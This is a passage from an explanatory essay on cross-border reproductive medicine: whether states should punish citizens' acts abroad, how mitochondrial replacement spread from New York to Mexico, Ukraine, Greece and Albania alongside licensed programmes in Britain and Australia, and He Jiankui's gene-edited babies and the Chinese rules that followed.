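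The legal scholar Richard Storrow objects, in Hertz and colleagues' summary, that people who can get treatment abroad stop fighting the law at home, so governments can pass stricter laws than they otherwise would. Hertz and colleagues tested a related idea by asking patients of the Spanish clinic whether uniform laws for the EU and the rest of the world should allow everyone to have infertility treatment. Of the 252 who had travelled there, 52% strongly agreed, compared with 96% of 45 Spanish patients. The researchers suggest that travellers feared a European debate might end the options they had used.

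That fits Storrow's account only in part. 1% of the travellers strongly agreed that their own country's system was fine as it was, so treatment abroad had not led them to accept the law at home. The travellers were older and less often Catholic than the Spanish patients, and only 23% of the former patients who received the survey answered it.

Italy is a better test of Storrow's claim, and it counts against it. Travel rose sharply after the 2004 law, but opponents forced a referendum the next year, which failed because too few people voted. They then challenged the law in court until judges had removed most of its main restrictions. Opponents also used the number of Italians going abroad for treatment as an argument against the law. Travel might still have weakened the opposition, since many of those who could pay had less reason to campaign, but it did not prevent the changes.

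A third response, which Hertz and colleagues attribute to the legal scholar Britta van Beers, is that a law still expresses what a society believes even when many people evade it. On this view, a ban serves a purpose even when patients travel, but the government has less reason to pursue people abroad because the law already expresses that belief at home.

### When a state should punish acts abroad

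I. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, reaches a less tolerant conclusion in *Circumvention Tourism* (2012). International law generally lets a state punish its citizens for what they do abroad, so he asks when it should. His answer depends on why the state bans the act at home. If the ban protects a victim from serious harm, the harm is the same abroad, and the state needs a reason to ignore it there.

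The case for punishing citizens for what they do abroad is strongest when the victim also belongs to the home country and cannot consent. Cohen's clearest example is a girl whose parents take her abroad for genital cutting, which Britain and several other countries already punish. He argues that, by the same reasoning, a state that bans abortion because it considers the fetus a person has a strong reason to punish citizens who travel for one. Someone who rejects the domestic ban can accept this argument, because it is only about consistency.

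Fertility treatment fits the reasoning less well. Many bans rest on the welfare of the future child, but the child would not exist without the treatment, so it is hard to say that the treatment made the child worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Other bans protect egg donors or surrogates, but when patients travel abroad, the donors and surrogates are usually citizens of the host country and have their own government to protect them.

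Defenders of the Italian law reply that surrogacy is wrong whatever the woman's nationality. *Open Reflections Starting From the New Regulation on Surrogacy (Law No. 169/2024)* (Prosperi, 2026) argues that surrogacy exploits vulnerable women and turns children into commodities, and that the law is fully compatible with the constitution's protection of human dignity. If that is right, a poorer country's permission does little to justify surrogacy there. The argument is less persuasive for surrogates in countries such as the United States, where *Open Reflections* reports that a surrogate must already have children and must not be in financial difficulty.

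In 2011, Pennings and his colleague Wannes Van Hoof replied to proposals of this kind by arguing that a state should not extend its criminal law abroad on questions where reasonable people and neighbouring democracies disagree. Cohen's reasoning suggests that if such disagreement is a reason for tolerance, it is also a reason to lift the domestic ban, since the state has already overruled its dissenters by banning the act at home. Pennings could accept that, since he wants looser laws anyway, but it is a problem for people who support a strict ban and also want to leave travellers alone.

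Some legal objections to Italy's ban on surrogacy abroad do not depend on whether surrogacy is wrong. Associazione Luca Coscioni's *Universal Crime of Surrogacy* (2024) argues that Italy should prosecute a citizen for an act abroad only if the act is also a crime there, because people must be able to know what the law forbids. Tumminello (2025), in *La nuova portata extraterritoriale del delitto di surrogazione di maternità*, finds tension between the law and EU rules on free movement, free provision of services and discrimination by nationality. The tension over discrimination arises because the law applies abroad only to Italian citizens, so a French couple living in Rome could use a surrogate in California without breaking it.

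Cohen's question also applies to the German rule that punishes scientists in Germany who help derive a stem cell line abroad. German lawmakers see the embryo as the victim, which gives them the kind of reason Cohen considers strongest. But the embryos come from foreign couples who donated them lawfully, and the couples' governments have decided that no one is wronged.

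## Mitochondrial replacement from New York to Mexico and beyond

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply its energy. They have 37 genes of their own, about 0.1% of human DNA, and a child inherits them only from the mother. Faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal diseases. The UK health department has estimated that these diseases affect one in 6,500 children born in the UK. Mitochondrial replacement, which newspapers often call three-person IVF, gives the child a donor's mitochondria and the parents' nuclear DNA.

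In 2016 John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, announced the first birth from one version of this technique after treating the mother in Mexico. People have cited the case ever since as an example of scientists going abroad to escape the law, although Zhang's team did nearly all the laboratory work in New York.

### Spindle transfer and pronuclear transfer

Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, describe two ways of doing it. Spindle transfer uses unfertilised eggs:

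1. Doctors collect eggs from the mother and from a donor with healthy mitochondria.
2. In a mature egg the chromosomes sit together on one side, on a structure called the spindle. An embryologist removes this cluster from both eggs and discards the donor's.
3. The embryologist puts the mother's chromosomes into the donor's emptied egg, which still contains the donor's mitochondria.
4. The father's sperm fertilises the rebuilt egg, and doctors transfer the resulting embryo to the mother's uterus.

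Pronuclear transfer makes the exchange after fertilisation:

1. The father's sperm fertilises both the mother's egg and the donor's egg.
2. For about a day, the DNA from the egg and the DNA from the sperm remain in two separate packages, the pronuclei. An embryologist removes both pronuclei from each fertilised egg and discards the pair from the donor's.
3. The embryologist puts the parents' pronuclei into the donor's emptied fertilised egg, which then develops as an embryo.

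Pronuclear transfer destroys one fertilised egg to rebuild another, so people who object to destroying embryos may accept spindle transfer but reject pronuclear transfer. Some legal systems make the same distinction.

Both methods transfer a few of the mother's mitochondria along with her DNA, because a little of the surrounding fluid comes with it. A child with a small share of faulty mitochondria usually stays healthy, but the share can grow as the embryo develops, which researchers call reversal.

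Families at risk have other options. If only some of the mother's mitochondria are faulty, a clinic may be able to test her embryos and choose one with a low share of faulty mitochondria. Women whose mitochondria are all faulty can use a donor's egg, but the child will not be genetically related to them. Few families therefore need mitochondrial replacement to avoid disease, but far more women might try it for infertility.

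### From New Jersey to Guangzhou

American doctors first used donor mitochondria in the 1990s, to treat infertility. In cytoplasmic transfer, an embryologist injects some fluid from a donor's egg, including mitochondria, into the patient's egg. WORLD's *Doctors studying 17 U.S. kids born using three-parent IVF process* reports that a New Jersey clinic began doing this in 1996. The clinic examined the health of the 17 children born through the procedure only when they were teenagers.

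In July 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told researchers by letter that anyone using such methods in patients first had to submit an investigational new drug application, a request to test a drug on people. The letter also covered moving a nucleus from one egg to another. The Swaddle's *Woman First to Give Birth After Using ‘Three‑Parent IVF’ to Treat Infertility* calls the requirement a ban and links it to developmental disorders in some of the children, though later research has not confirmed that the procedure caused them. The FDA only required an application, but American clinics stopped offering the treatment.

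Zhang had studied the transfer of nuclei between human eggs at New York University in the 1990s. After the FDA's letter, he worked with doctors in Guangzhou, in southern China, to treat a woman whose embryos had all stopped growing in two rounds of IVF. According to Ishii (2017), the team used pronuclear transfer and the woman became pregnant with triplets. Doctors removed one fetus, and the other two later died. Zhang and his colleagues nevertheless presented the pregnancy as a promising result at a conference in 2003.

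The same year, China's health ministry prohibited clinics from transferring nuclei or cytoplasm between human eggs to treat infertility, which ruled out spindle transfer and pronuclear transfer. Ishii describes the ban as a response to this kind of research.

The Guangzhou treatment was probably displacement, since the Americans could not have done it at home without applying for permission. But it was also a joint project with local doctors, like Izpisua Belmonte's monkey experiments in Kunming, and Chinese doctors might have tried the method without American help. China was open to such work for only a short time.

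### One embryo in two countries

The parents in the 2016 case were Jordanian. Two of their children had died of Leigh syndrome, at eight months and at six years, and the mother had lost four other pregnancies. According to Ishii, more than 95% of her mitochondrial DNA carried the mutation, so testing her embryos would not have found a healthy one. The couple preferred spindle transfer to pronuclear transfer for religious reasons.

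Zhang's team rebuilt five of her eggs and fertilised them. Four developed far enough to transfer, but three of those had the wrong number of chromosomes. The remaining embryo developed into a boy, who was born on 6 April 2016. Zhang's group reported that between about 2% and 9% of the mitochondrial DNA in his tissue samples came from his mother.

The first accounts, which Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano relied on, placed the whole procedure in Guadalajara, where Zhang's clinic had a branch. The team's own 2017 case report described a different sequence of events.

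| Step | Place |
|---|---|
| Collecting the eggs | New York |
| Spindle transfer and fertilisation | New York |
| Growing, testing and freezing the embryos | New York |
| Transferring one embryo to the mother's uterus | Guadalajara |

Only the last step, the embryo transfer, moved to Mexico. It is also the easiest step, and any fertility clinic can do it with a frozen embryo. Nakauchi needed a new laboratory and a $6 million grant to continue his work in California, whereas Zhang needed a courier and a clinic he already had.

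By making the trip, Zhang's team avoided a 2001 requirement to ask the FDA for permission first. Many accounts instead cite a clause in the US federal budget that blocks research on this technique, but Congress passed it too late to be the direct cause. The baby was born at or near full term in early April 2016, so doctors transferred the embryo in July or August 2015, and the clause did not pass until that December. Zhang could still have applied to the FDA that summer, and the agency could have considered the request. The process might have taken years and ended in refusal, but nobody had yet forbidden the research.

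The couple could not have had the procedure in Britain at that point either. Regulations permitting it took effect there on 29 October 2015, but no clinic had a licence until 2017.

Zhang's team went ahead with the New York work without permission instead of stopping it or moving it abroad. Studies that compare countries' output would miss this response to a restriction, because the research appears as American work that continued normally.

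### A clause that stops the regulator from reading

The clause bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge any application for a study that would deliberately create or alter a human embryo to carry "a heritable genetic modification". The agency must treat such an application as if it had never been received.

The second part is needed because an American drug trial can normally start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only cut off the money for reading applications, the 30 days would have run out and the trials would have become lawful by default. Because the law treats the application as never received, the 30 days never begin.

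Bush's stem cell policy withheld public money from scientists, but those with private donors could continue their work. The 2015 clause withholds money from the FDA, whose permission no donor can replace, so this budget measure works as a complete ban without mentioning one. It lapses unless Congress renews it each year, which Congress has done.

The wording may leave a gap for male embryos. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano point out that replacing the mitochondria in a male embryo is not a heritable change, because men do not pass on their mitochondria. In early 2016 a National Academies panel, advising the FDA at its request, concluded that the technique could be ethically acceptable within limits and recommended starting with male embryos. An FDA spokesperson nevertheless said that research using the technique to prevent mitochondrial disease could not take place in the United States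 that year. Zhang's embryo was male, but the FDA has never accepted the distinction between male and female embryos.

### Whether Mexico had rules

New Scientist, which broke the story in September 2016, quoted Zhang as saying that his team had gone to Mexico because "there are no rules" there. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano think he meant that no Mexican law mentions the technique. They argue that the treatment was unlawful anyway:

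1. Mexico's General Health Law does not specifically regulate fertility treatment, but federal regulations on health research apply to experiments in that field.
2. Mitochondrial replacement is still experimental, so using it on a patient counts as research.
3. Article 56 of the regulations allows research on assisted fertilisation only "to solve sterility problems that cannot be solved otherwise".
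4. The mother had already given birth to two children. Zhang's team was trying to prevent a disease, which Article 56 does not accept as a reason.

The penalties they list include closing the clinic, detention for up to 36 hours and a fine of up to about $62,000. Even the maximum fine would hardly have deterred a commercial clinic, since it was less than the roughly $80,000 per patient that Zhang's company later advertised for treatment in Guadalajara, according to BioEdge.

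State law was potentially much harsher. The constitution of Jalisco, the state that includes Guadalajara, protects human life from fertilisation. Pronuclear transfer would have violated it by destroying a fertilised egg. Spindle transfer does not destroy one, but Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano argue that anyone who deliberately discarded the three abnormal embryos in Jalisco could in theory face a homicide charge carrying a sentence of 12 to 18 years.

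This part of their argument depends on the embryos having been in Jalisco. The team made and tested them in New York, so it had no need to send the abnormal ones to Mexico. The argument from Article 56 is less affected, because putting an experimental embryo into a patient still looks like research on assisted fertilisation, even if the embryo came from elsewhere.

Ishii suggests several replies Zhang could make. The regulations do not define sterility, and a medical textbook describes it in terms of couples who fail to conceive over a long period. The mother had lost four pregnancies, so her doctors might have diagnosed a sterility problem at some stage, and embryo testing could not have solved it. Another article of the regulations permits research on pregnant women that improves the fetus's chance of survival at minimal risk to the woman, and the mother's mutation often causes miscarriage.

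The first reply seems weak, because the textbook definition covers women who do not conceive, and the patient had conceived at least six times before the treatment. The article on pregnant women also fits poorly, since she was not pregnant when the team rebuilt her eggs. Ishii does show that the case against Zhang relies on an undefined word, which a Mexican court might have interpreted in his favor.

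He also points out that, if Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano are right, Mexican rules forbid mitochondrial replacement for fertile women who carry a deadly disease, the group it was designed for, but allow it for some infertile women, for whom there is less evidence of a benefit. Ishii expected clinics to take advantage of this by inviting infertile patients from the United States and China to Mexico.

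In Mexico the publicity mostly helped people who wanted a stricter law. Congress was already debating amendments on assisted reproduction, and conservative politicians argued that an imperfect law was better than the risk of more experiments like Zhang's. Their proposals would have banned genetically modified embryos and all experiments on embryos. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, who consider the technique acceptable in principle, complain that Zhang strengthened the case for bad legislation in a country not his own.

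### The FDA's letter to Zhang

On 22 April 2016, sixteen days after the birth, Zhang asked the FDA for a meeting about a clinical trial. By then the budget clause was in force, and the agency declined. In his request, he also promised that his company, Darwin Life, would not use spindle transfer again in the United States to support treatment abroad until the FDA had authorised a trial.

The FDA (2017) wrote to Zhang on 4 August of the following year, after his case report had shown where the work took place. It reasoned that spindle transfer changes cells so much that the resulting embryo counts as a drug and a biological product. Nobody may use such a product on patients without a licence or an approved trial, and Congress had barred the agency from approving trials of this kind. Exporting an unapproved product requires an exemption, and Zhang's shipment to Mexico did not qualify for any.

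In the letter, the FDA also objected to his advertising. Despite his promise, the companies' websites still presented mitochondrial replacement as "the first proven treatment for certain genetic disorders" and as a solution to age-related infertility. The FDA asked Zhang to explain in writing how he would correct the violation, but the letter imposed no penalty. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*, he took down Darwin Life's website and said he would comply.

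The export violation occurred only because the team had made the embryo in New York. If the mother and the donor had flown to Guadalajara and the embryologists had worked there, no embryo would have crossed the border. The letter therefore made it riskier to split the procedure between two countries, but the FDA still had little power over a clinic that did everything abroad.

### Infertility treatment in Ukraine and Greece

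A clinic of that kind already existed in Kyiv. Its director, Valery Zukin, used pronuclear transfer for infertility, and one of his patients gave birth in January 2017. Ishii found no Ukrainian rules on changes to human DNA that children could inherit. Zhang later partnered with Zukin in a company called Darwin Life-Nadiya. Zhang also reportedly discussed opening a clinic with He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who created the first gene-edited babies.

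The work in Kyiv does not count as displaced research, because Ukraine allowed its doctors to do it. But some of the patients, like the Germans who went to Czech clinics for donated eggs, were buying a treatment their own countries did not permit. WHYY's *Clinic claims success in making babies with 3 parents' DNA* reports that one of Zukin's pregnant patients came from Sweden and that women from Britain, Brazil and Israel were also in treatment.

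Mullin (2019), in *Controversial ‘3-Parent Baby’ Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women*, reported that the clinic's own doctors had found no improvement in the chance of having a baby for women aged 37 and over, who were the clinic's best market.

The Spanish company Embryotools ran a more formal study with a clinic in Athens, using spindle transfer in younger women whose IVF had repeatedly failed. The first baby was born on 9 April 2019, according to The Scientist's *Three Parent IVF Trialed for Infertility*. The mother was 32 and had had two operations for endometriosis and four failed rounds of IVF. Soon afterwards ESHRE urged "extreme caution" in using the technique for infertility, because nobody had shown that it produced more births than ordinary IVF. OneZero reported that the Greek and Ukrainian clinics would continue anyway.

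The Greek pilot study led to the birth of six children. It had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the women would have had a baby after another ordinary round of IVF. Its lead author, Nuno Costa-Borges, has warned about this and the small number of patients.

The infertility work produced one important safety finding. MIT Technology Review's *The idea of using a “three-parent baby” technique for infertility* (2023) described two babies, born to infertile couples, who had far more of their mothers' mitochondria than doctors had expected. The children should be fine, since their mothers carried no disease mutation, but the same result in a family with Leigh syndrome could make a child ill. Callaway (2025) later reported unexpectedly high levels of maternal mitochondria in two of the seven children in the Greek group.

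### Albania and the market in 2026

War has changed where the treatment is available. WPLG's *South Florida couple’s IVF journey leads to overseas fertility procedure* (2026) describes how Heidy Willis turned to the technique after years of failed IVF. Ukrainian doctors had moved to Albania because of the war, and Willis followed them there and had twins. American law explains why she had to leave Florida, but not why the doctors moved. Someone who knew only about the laws might wrongly conclude that they caused mitochondrial replacement to shift to Albania.

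In July 2026, the journal Nature found clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine advertising mitochondrial replacement online to "rejuvenate" older women's eggs, for more than £5,000 per embryo transfer. *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation*, BioNews' summary of the findings, reports that Nature found no high-quality studies to justify this use. Tracey Sainsbury, a British fertility counsellor, told BioNews that more patients were asking her about the technique, and that some thought it resembled ICSI, the routine injection of a sperm into an egg.

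In November the health news site STAT reported on a British couple who had spent several years trying for a second child. According to UA.News' *Older women offered experimental MRT*, the couple paid an American company, International Fertility Group, tens of thousands of dollars for access to the procedure abroad. STAT found that patients travelled to a clinic in Albania. The company said the treatment could help older women, whose chances with IVF fall steeply after 40. Seven years earlier, the Ukrainian doctors had found no benefit in that age group.

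If International Fertility Group only recruits patients and the Albanian clinic makes the embryos, nobody exports an embryo from the United States, so the FDA's strongest argument against Zhang does not apply to the company. The FDA could still object to its advertising.

It is unclear how many patients are involved, and neither investigation's published summary gives a number. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against the technique, says the reproductive tourism industry now routinely offers it, but an advertisement shows only that a clinic is willing to provide a treatment.

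Some lawyers see the travel as a reason to change American law. Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, argues that recent studies show the technique can help women with poor eggs and repeated IVF failures have healthy children, and that legal barriers are harming these patients. The Greek births show that some such women can have a baby this way, but without a control group the study cannot show that the technique made the difference. Lifting the budget clause would at least allow an American trial that could test this. Clinics abroad have little commercial reason to run one, because their customers are paying for the treatment itself and few would agree to be randomly assigned to either it or ordinary IVF.

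### The licensed programmes in Britain and Australia

Britain became the first country to explicitly legalise mitochondrial replacement in 2015, but only for women at high risk of passing on a serious mitochondrial disease. The fertility regulator gave Newcastle University the first licence in March 2017 (Grant, *U.K. Moves Forward With Three-Parent IVF*). Newcastle is still the only licensed centre, and the regulator must approve each patient's treatment separately.

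The Newcastle team, which uses pronuclear transfer, published its first results in July 2025, eight years after receiving the licence. Of 22 women treated, seven had given birth to eight babies, including twins. *8 Babies Born Using New IVF Technique to Prevent Rare Genetic Diseases* reports that the technique cut the faulty mitochondrial DNA by 95% to 100% in six babies and by 77% to 88% in the other two.

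All eight were healthy. One had been treated for an irregular heartbeat and another had had an episode of epilepsy, but the doctors did not think mitochondria had caused either problem. Reporter.gr's *Βρετανία* reports that three babies had detectable levels of faulty mitochondria, at 5–20% in blood and urine, well below the 80% that doctors consider dangerous. But these levels can rise, so the team will have to keep testing the children. Andy Greenfield, a reproductive medicine specialist at Oxford who did not take part, praised the system for monitoring mothers and infants, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

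In 2022 Australia became the second country to legalise the technique, and it chose to begin with a single national trial. Researchers and regulators were still preparing the trial in November 2026, according to UA.News' *New data from the UK raise questions about MRT risks*.

| | Britain | Greek pilot study | Commercial clinics in Ukraine and Albania | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing disease | Infertility | Infertility | Preventing disease |
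| Progress | Legal in 2015, licence in 2017, first results in 2025 | First birth in 2019, results in 2023 | First Ukrainian birth in 2017 | Legal in 2022, trial not yet started |
| Oversight | One licensed clinic, approval for each patient | Study without a control group | No specific rules in Ukraine in 2017 | Licensed national trial |
| Children reported | Eight | Six in the published study | No complete count | None |

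The licensed programmes are much slower. Zhang's patient gave birth before Newcastle had a licence, and the Kyiv clinic's first baby was born two months before the licence was granted. Delay matters because the disease kills young children, and a woman in her late thirties when Parliament voted might have been too old for treatment by the time Newcastle could offer it.

Britain compares less well on published data than its reputation suggests. In March 2023 MIT Technology Review criticized the Newcastle team for not releasing any results in nearly six years. By then the Greek group had already published its finding of reversal, the result that matters most to families with mitochondrial disease. However, Newcastle's eventual report covers every woman treated, including those who did not have a baby. A commercial clinic's advertisement doesn't tell patients how many women were treated in total,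 and Zhang's case report describes only one child.

Britain's clearest advantage is that it can monitor the children's health. The Newcastle families are covered by a national health service, and the same doctors can call them back for tests. A clinic in Kyiv or Tirana has to rely on parents in Stockholm or São Paulo to send updates, and they may prefer not to think about the procedure again. Zhang told Nature in 2016 that his group planned to monitor the boy, as Scientific American's *"3-Parent Baby" Claim Raises Hopes—and Ethical Concerns* reported. By 2017 the boy's parents had declined further tests of his mitochondria unless he needed them medically.

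Bert Smeets, who studies mitochondrial diseases at Maastricht University, warned in 2026 that the public may wrongly see the technique as completely safe. The eight healthy British babies may have added to that impression. A company selling the treatment to older women can cite them, even though their mothers were treated to avoid passing on mitochondrial disease. Newcastle and the Australian trial accept only families at risk of such disease, so neither would have treated the British couple in STAT's report.

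## He Jiankui's gene-edited babies and the companies that followed

On 26 November 2018 news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, had created the first gene-edited babies. His team had altered the DNA of embryos and then transferred the embryos to their mothers. This is heritable genome editing, because the children can pass the change on to their descendants. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that some people see the experiment as "ethical dumping", the accusation PETA made against Logothetis. On that view, the experiment would count as displacement, because foreign restrictions pushed the work to a country with looser rules.

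### The experiment in Shenzhen

He Jiankui went to the United States in 2007 for a doctorate with Michael Deem, a biophysicist at Rice University. He then worked at Stanford with Stephen Quake, who develops ways of reading DNA. According to Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019), he answered an advertisement in 2011 from a new university in Shenzhen, the Southern University of Science and Technology. He set up his laboratory there in 2012 with a reported $6 million from the Peacock Plan, a city programme to attract researchers back to China. He later told a Chinese magazine that Shenzhen's generosity to start-ups was the main attraction. He also founded a DNA-sequencing company, Direct Genomics.

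Jennifer Doudna's laboratory in California published the first paper presenting CRISPR as a gene-editing tool in June 2012. He Jiankui had already announced his plans in Shenzhen by then, so he cannot have returned to China to escape American rules on using CRISPR in embryos.

The embryo project began in June 2016, according to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), which summarises the provincial investigation. He Jiankui recruited eight couples in which only the man had HIV. The team washed the sperm to remove the virus, fertilised the eggs and used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. Washing the sperm prevented the father from infecting the child, so the edit could only protect the children from catching HIV later in life.

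One couple withdrew and five did not conceive. One of the two remaining women had twin girls in autumn 2018, and the other had a baby the next year. He Jiankui told a summit in Hong Kong that one twin did not have the edit in both copies of the gene and so would not be protected.

In early 2017 He Jiankui told a small meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later he applied for ethics approval to create gene-edited babies.

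### Money, ethics papers and Chinese rules

Investigators in Guangdong found that He Jiankui had raised the money for the experiment himself. But Quartz's *China might have funded the Crispr baby experiment it distanced itself from* describes project documents, obtained by STAT, that listed three Chinese public bodies as funders: the science ministry, a Shenzhen city commission and He's own university. According to Futurism, the ministry replied that, based on the preliminary investigation, it had not funded his editing of human genomes.

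The ethics application went to a women's and children's hospital in Shenzhen. It carried the signatures of seven committee members, and the committee's chair had once been a director of Direct Genomics. The hospital later denied that the committee had met and said it suspected forgery. China barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so He Jiankui arranged for others to take the blood tests in the volunteers' place.

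China's health ministry issued guidelines in 2003 in response to Zhang's work in Guangzhou. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* notes that they also prohibited gene editing to treat infertility. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes a wider ban, on manipulating the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. He Jiankui broke the guidelines in the following decade.

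But the guidelines were weaker than a law and harder to enforce. Before 2018, no Chinese law or regulation directly addressed the editing of human embryos, according to *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*. The relevant provisions were scattered among several ministries, which had not kept them up to date with the technology.

### The American colleagues

Deem's involvement is the best evidence that the experiment was partly foreign. In June 2017 he attended the first meeting at which He Jiankui took couples through the consent forms. STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In ‘CRISPR Babies’ Project* (2019) reported that the paper submitted to *Nature* named Deem as its senior author. According to Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, STAT quoted a source in 2022 who said Deem had regularly received data on the research subjects,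 including DNA sequences from the edited children.

Deem denied this through his lawyers, who had earlier said that he did no human research on the project and did not meet the parents of the edited children or anyone else whose embryos the team edited. Rice conducted an ethics investigation, and Deem left the university in the summer of 2020.

Other Americans knew about the plan without taking part. Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. Quake said he had advised his former colleague against the experiment and, when He Jiankui persisted, had told him to get proper ethical approval. In January 2018, when the trial was already well under way, Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician, spent more than half an hour explaining to He Jiankui why it was wrong, and assumed he had dissuaded him.

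Stanford later cleared Quake, Porteus and the bioethicist William Hurlbut of wrongdoing. In Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement*, the Stanford law professor Hank Greely says he wishes each had done more, but wishes even more that science had a framework for reporting such plans.

Rice's response came close to an extraterritorial rule. The university said that no clinical work had taken place in the United States, but that the work violated its guidelines on scientific conduct "regardless of where it was conducted", according to CBS News' *Rice University investigates scientist who worked with researcher on gene-editing babies*. An employer can apply its standards to staff abroad without any new law, but only if it knows what they are doing, and Rice said it had not known about Deem's work.

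### Foreign restrictions or weak enforcement

The United States forbade this kind of editing through the budget clause that also blocks mitochondrial replacement. But the experiment counts as displacement only if the American ban is the reason it took place in China.

The project would very probably have gone ahead in Shenzhen even if the United States had allowed it, although Deem may have found it easier to help abroad than at home. He Jiankui had already worked in Shenzhen for four years when the project began, and his laboratory, volunteers and known funders were all in China. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that he or Deem planned a version in Texas or California. The papers they had written together were mostly mathematical, on subjects such as the CRISPR system in bacteria and the evolution of influenza.

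Foreign caution may still have had an indirect effect. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou became the first to edit human embryos, using ones that could not develop into a baby. Many Western scientists thought even this went too far, so Chinese laboratories faced little competition, much as Israeli and Singaporean laboratories gained from American reluctance over stem cells. The lack of competition might have encouraged He Jiankui to think he could be first, but it would not mean that any American project had moved to China.

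The alternative explanation is that China failed to enforce its own rules. If the hospital or the health authorities had checked the ethics papers properly, He Jiankui would have had to stop or find another country. Some evidence suggests that checking would have been easy. He entered the trial in an official Chinese registry, where a reporter from MIT Technology Review found it, although only after the twins were born. His confidants included at least one Chinese politician. George Church, a Harvard geneticist with many collaborators in China, found it inconceivable that the government had not known.

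Church's inference is weaker evidence than the registry entry, because a government that watches its citizens closely may still not read ethics applications. The forgeries and substituted blood tests suggest that He Jiankui expected somebody to check. Controls existed, but he was able to evade them because they relied on paperwork from the people they were meant to control.

In Russia, the scientist Denis Rebrikov publicly proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Zou and colleagues report that he has not done so, because the Russian authorities have not approved it. Rebrikov faced an international consensus similar to the one He Jiankui faced, but he asked for permission and waited.

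Nor was weak enforcement only a Chinese problem. Zhang had also done the restricted laboratory work at home without permission, in New York.

### The conviction and the new laws

On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that all three defendants pleaded guilty. Zhang Renli, from a medical institute in Guangdong, received two years in prison, and Qin Jinzhou, from another institute there, received a suspended sentence of 18 months.

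The court heard the case in private, citing the families' privacy. It concluded that He Jiankui had seen commercial potential in embryo editing and had acted for profit, according to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). But Ferrell told Science that he did not think wealth motivated his former employer.

The offence was illegal medical practice, under the criminal code's ban on treating patients without a licence. None of the three was a qualified doctor. A licensed fertility specialist who did the same thing might have been harder to convict, since the 2003 guidelines carried no comparable criminal penalty. *Legal reflections* compares the sentence with maximum terms of ten years in Britain and 20 in France for similar conduct.

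China then closed this gap. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes the first two changes, and Zou and colleagues confirm that the criminal law now prohibits implanting edited embryos.

| In force | Rule | What it means for embryo editing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Civil Code, Article 1009 | Research on human genes and embryos must follow the law and must not harm health, offend ethics or damage the public interest |
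| March 2021 | Criminal Law, Amendment XI | Implanting an edited human embryo in a person or animal is a crime |
| 2024 | Science ministry's ethical guideline | All clinical research that edits eggs, sperm or embryos is "irresponsible and not permitted" |
| May 2026 | State Council Order No. 818 | Clinical research may not use techniques that the law bans, and breaches carry tougher penalties |

The 2024 wording comes from the Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Irresponsible’: China bans clinical research on germline human gene editing* (2024). The newest rule, the *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research* (2025) from China's State Council, covers new biomedical techniques in general. It also speeds up permitted work by setting a deadline of 20 working days for approvals, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *China’s New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game*.

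Chinese scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* explains that they need an expert committee's approval and the informed consent of everyone concerned. The law would give scientists a reason to move abroad only if they wanted to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

A recent case casts doubt on how well hospitals apply such rules. In March 2025 a young girl died in Shanghai after an experimental treatment that delivered gene editors to her brain. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that her parents had paid $860,000 towards its development. The treatment would not have changed the DNA of any children she had, so the ban on embryo editing did not apply. But the hospital's ethics committee had approved it on insufficient safety evidence, and the researchers published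 related results without disclosing her death.

The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* reports that in November 2026 the authorities dismissed two of the researchers and barred them from government science projects for five years. Leading hospitals had been able to approve such trials without the national drug regulator. Joy Zhang, who studies Chinese science at the University of Kent, considers this case more worrying than He Jiankui's because well-established scientists at a prestigious university were responsible. Qiu (2026), in *What China’s Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, sees a pattern going back to at least 2006, when foreign patients travelled to China for unproven stem cell treatments.

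### Plans for a clinic in Thailand or Hainan

He Jiankui did consider operating under another country's rules, but for the business he hoped to build after the trial. In August 2017 he asked Steve Lombardi, an American consultant who had run a sequencing company, to find investors for a "genetic medical tourism" firm. The firm would operate in China or in Thailand, where the regulations might be less strict. Lombardi found several groups who wanted to hear more, but He Jiankui withdrew in January 2018.

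That August he visited John Zhang's fertility centre in New York, which was advertising to Chinese couples. They discussed opening a clinic together in China. In October, according to a source quoted by Science, they went to Hainan, an island province that planned to become a centre for medical tourism, and presented their ideas to provincial officials.

Zhang at first told Science that he barely knew He Jiankui. When reporters described the meetings, he called them a "scientific brainstorm" and conceded that the two men had discussed a possible clinic. He denied any involvement with the edited babies, said CRISPR was still too unreliable for such use, and ruled out further collaboration.

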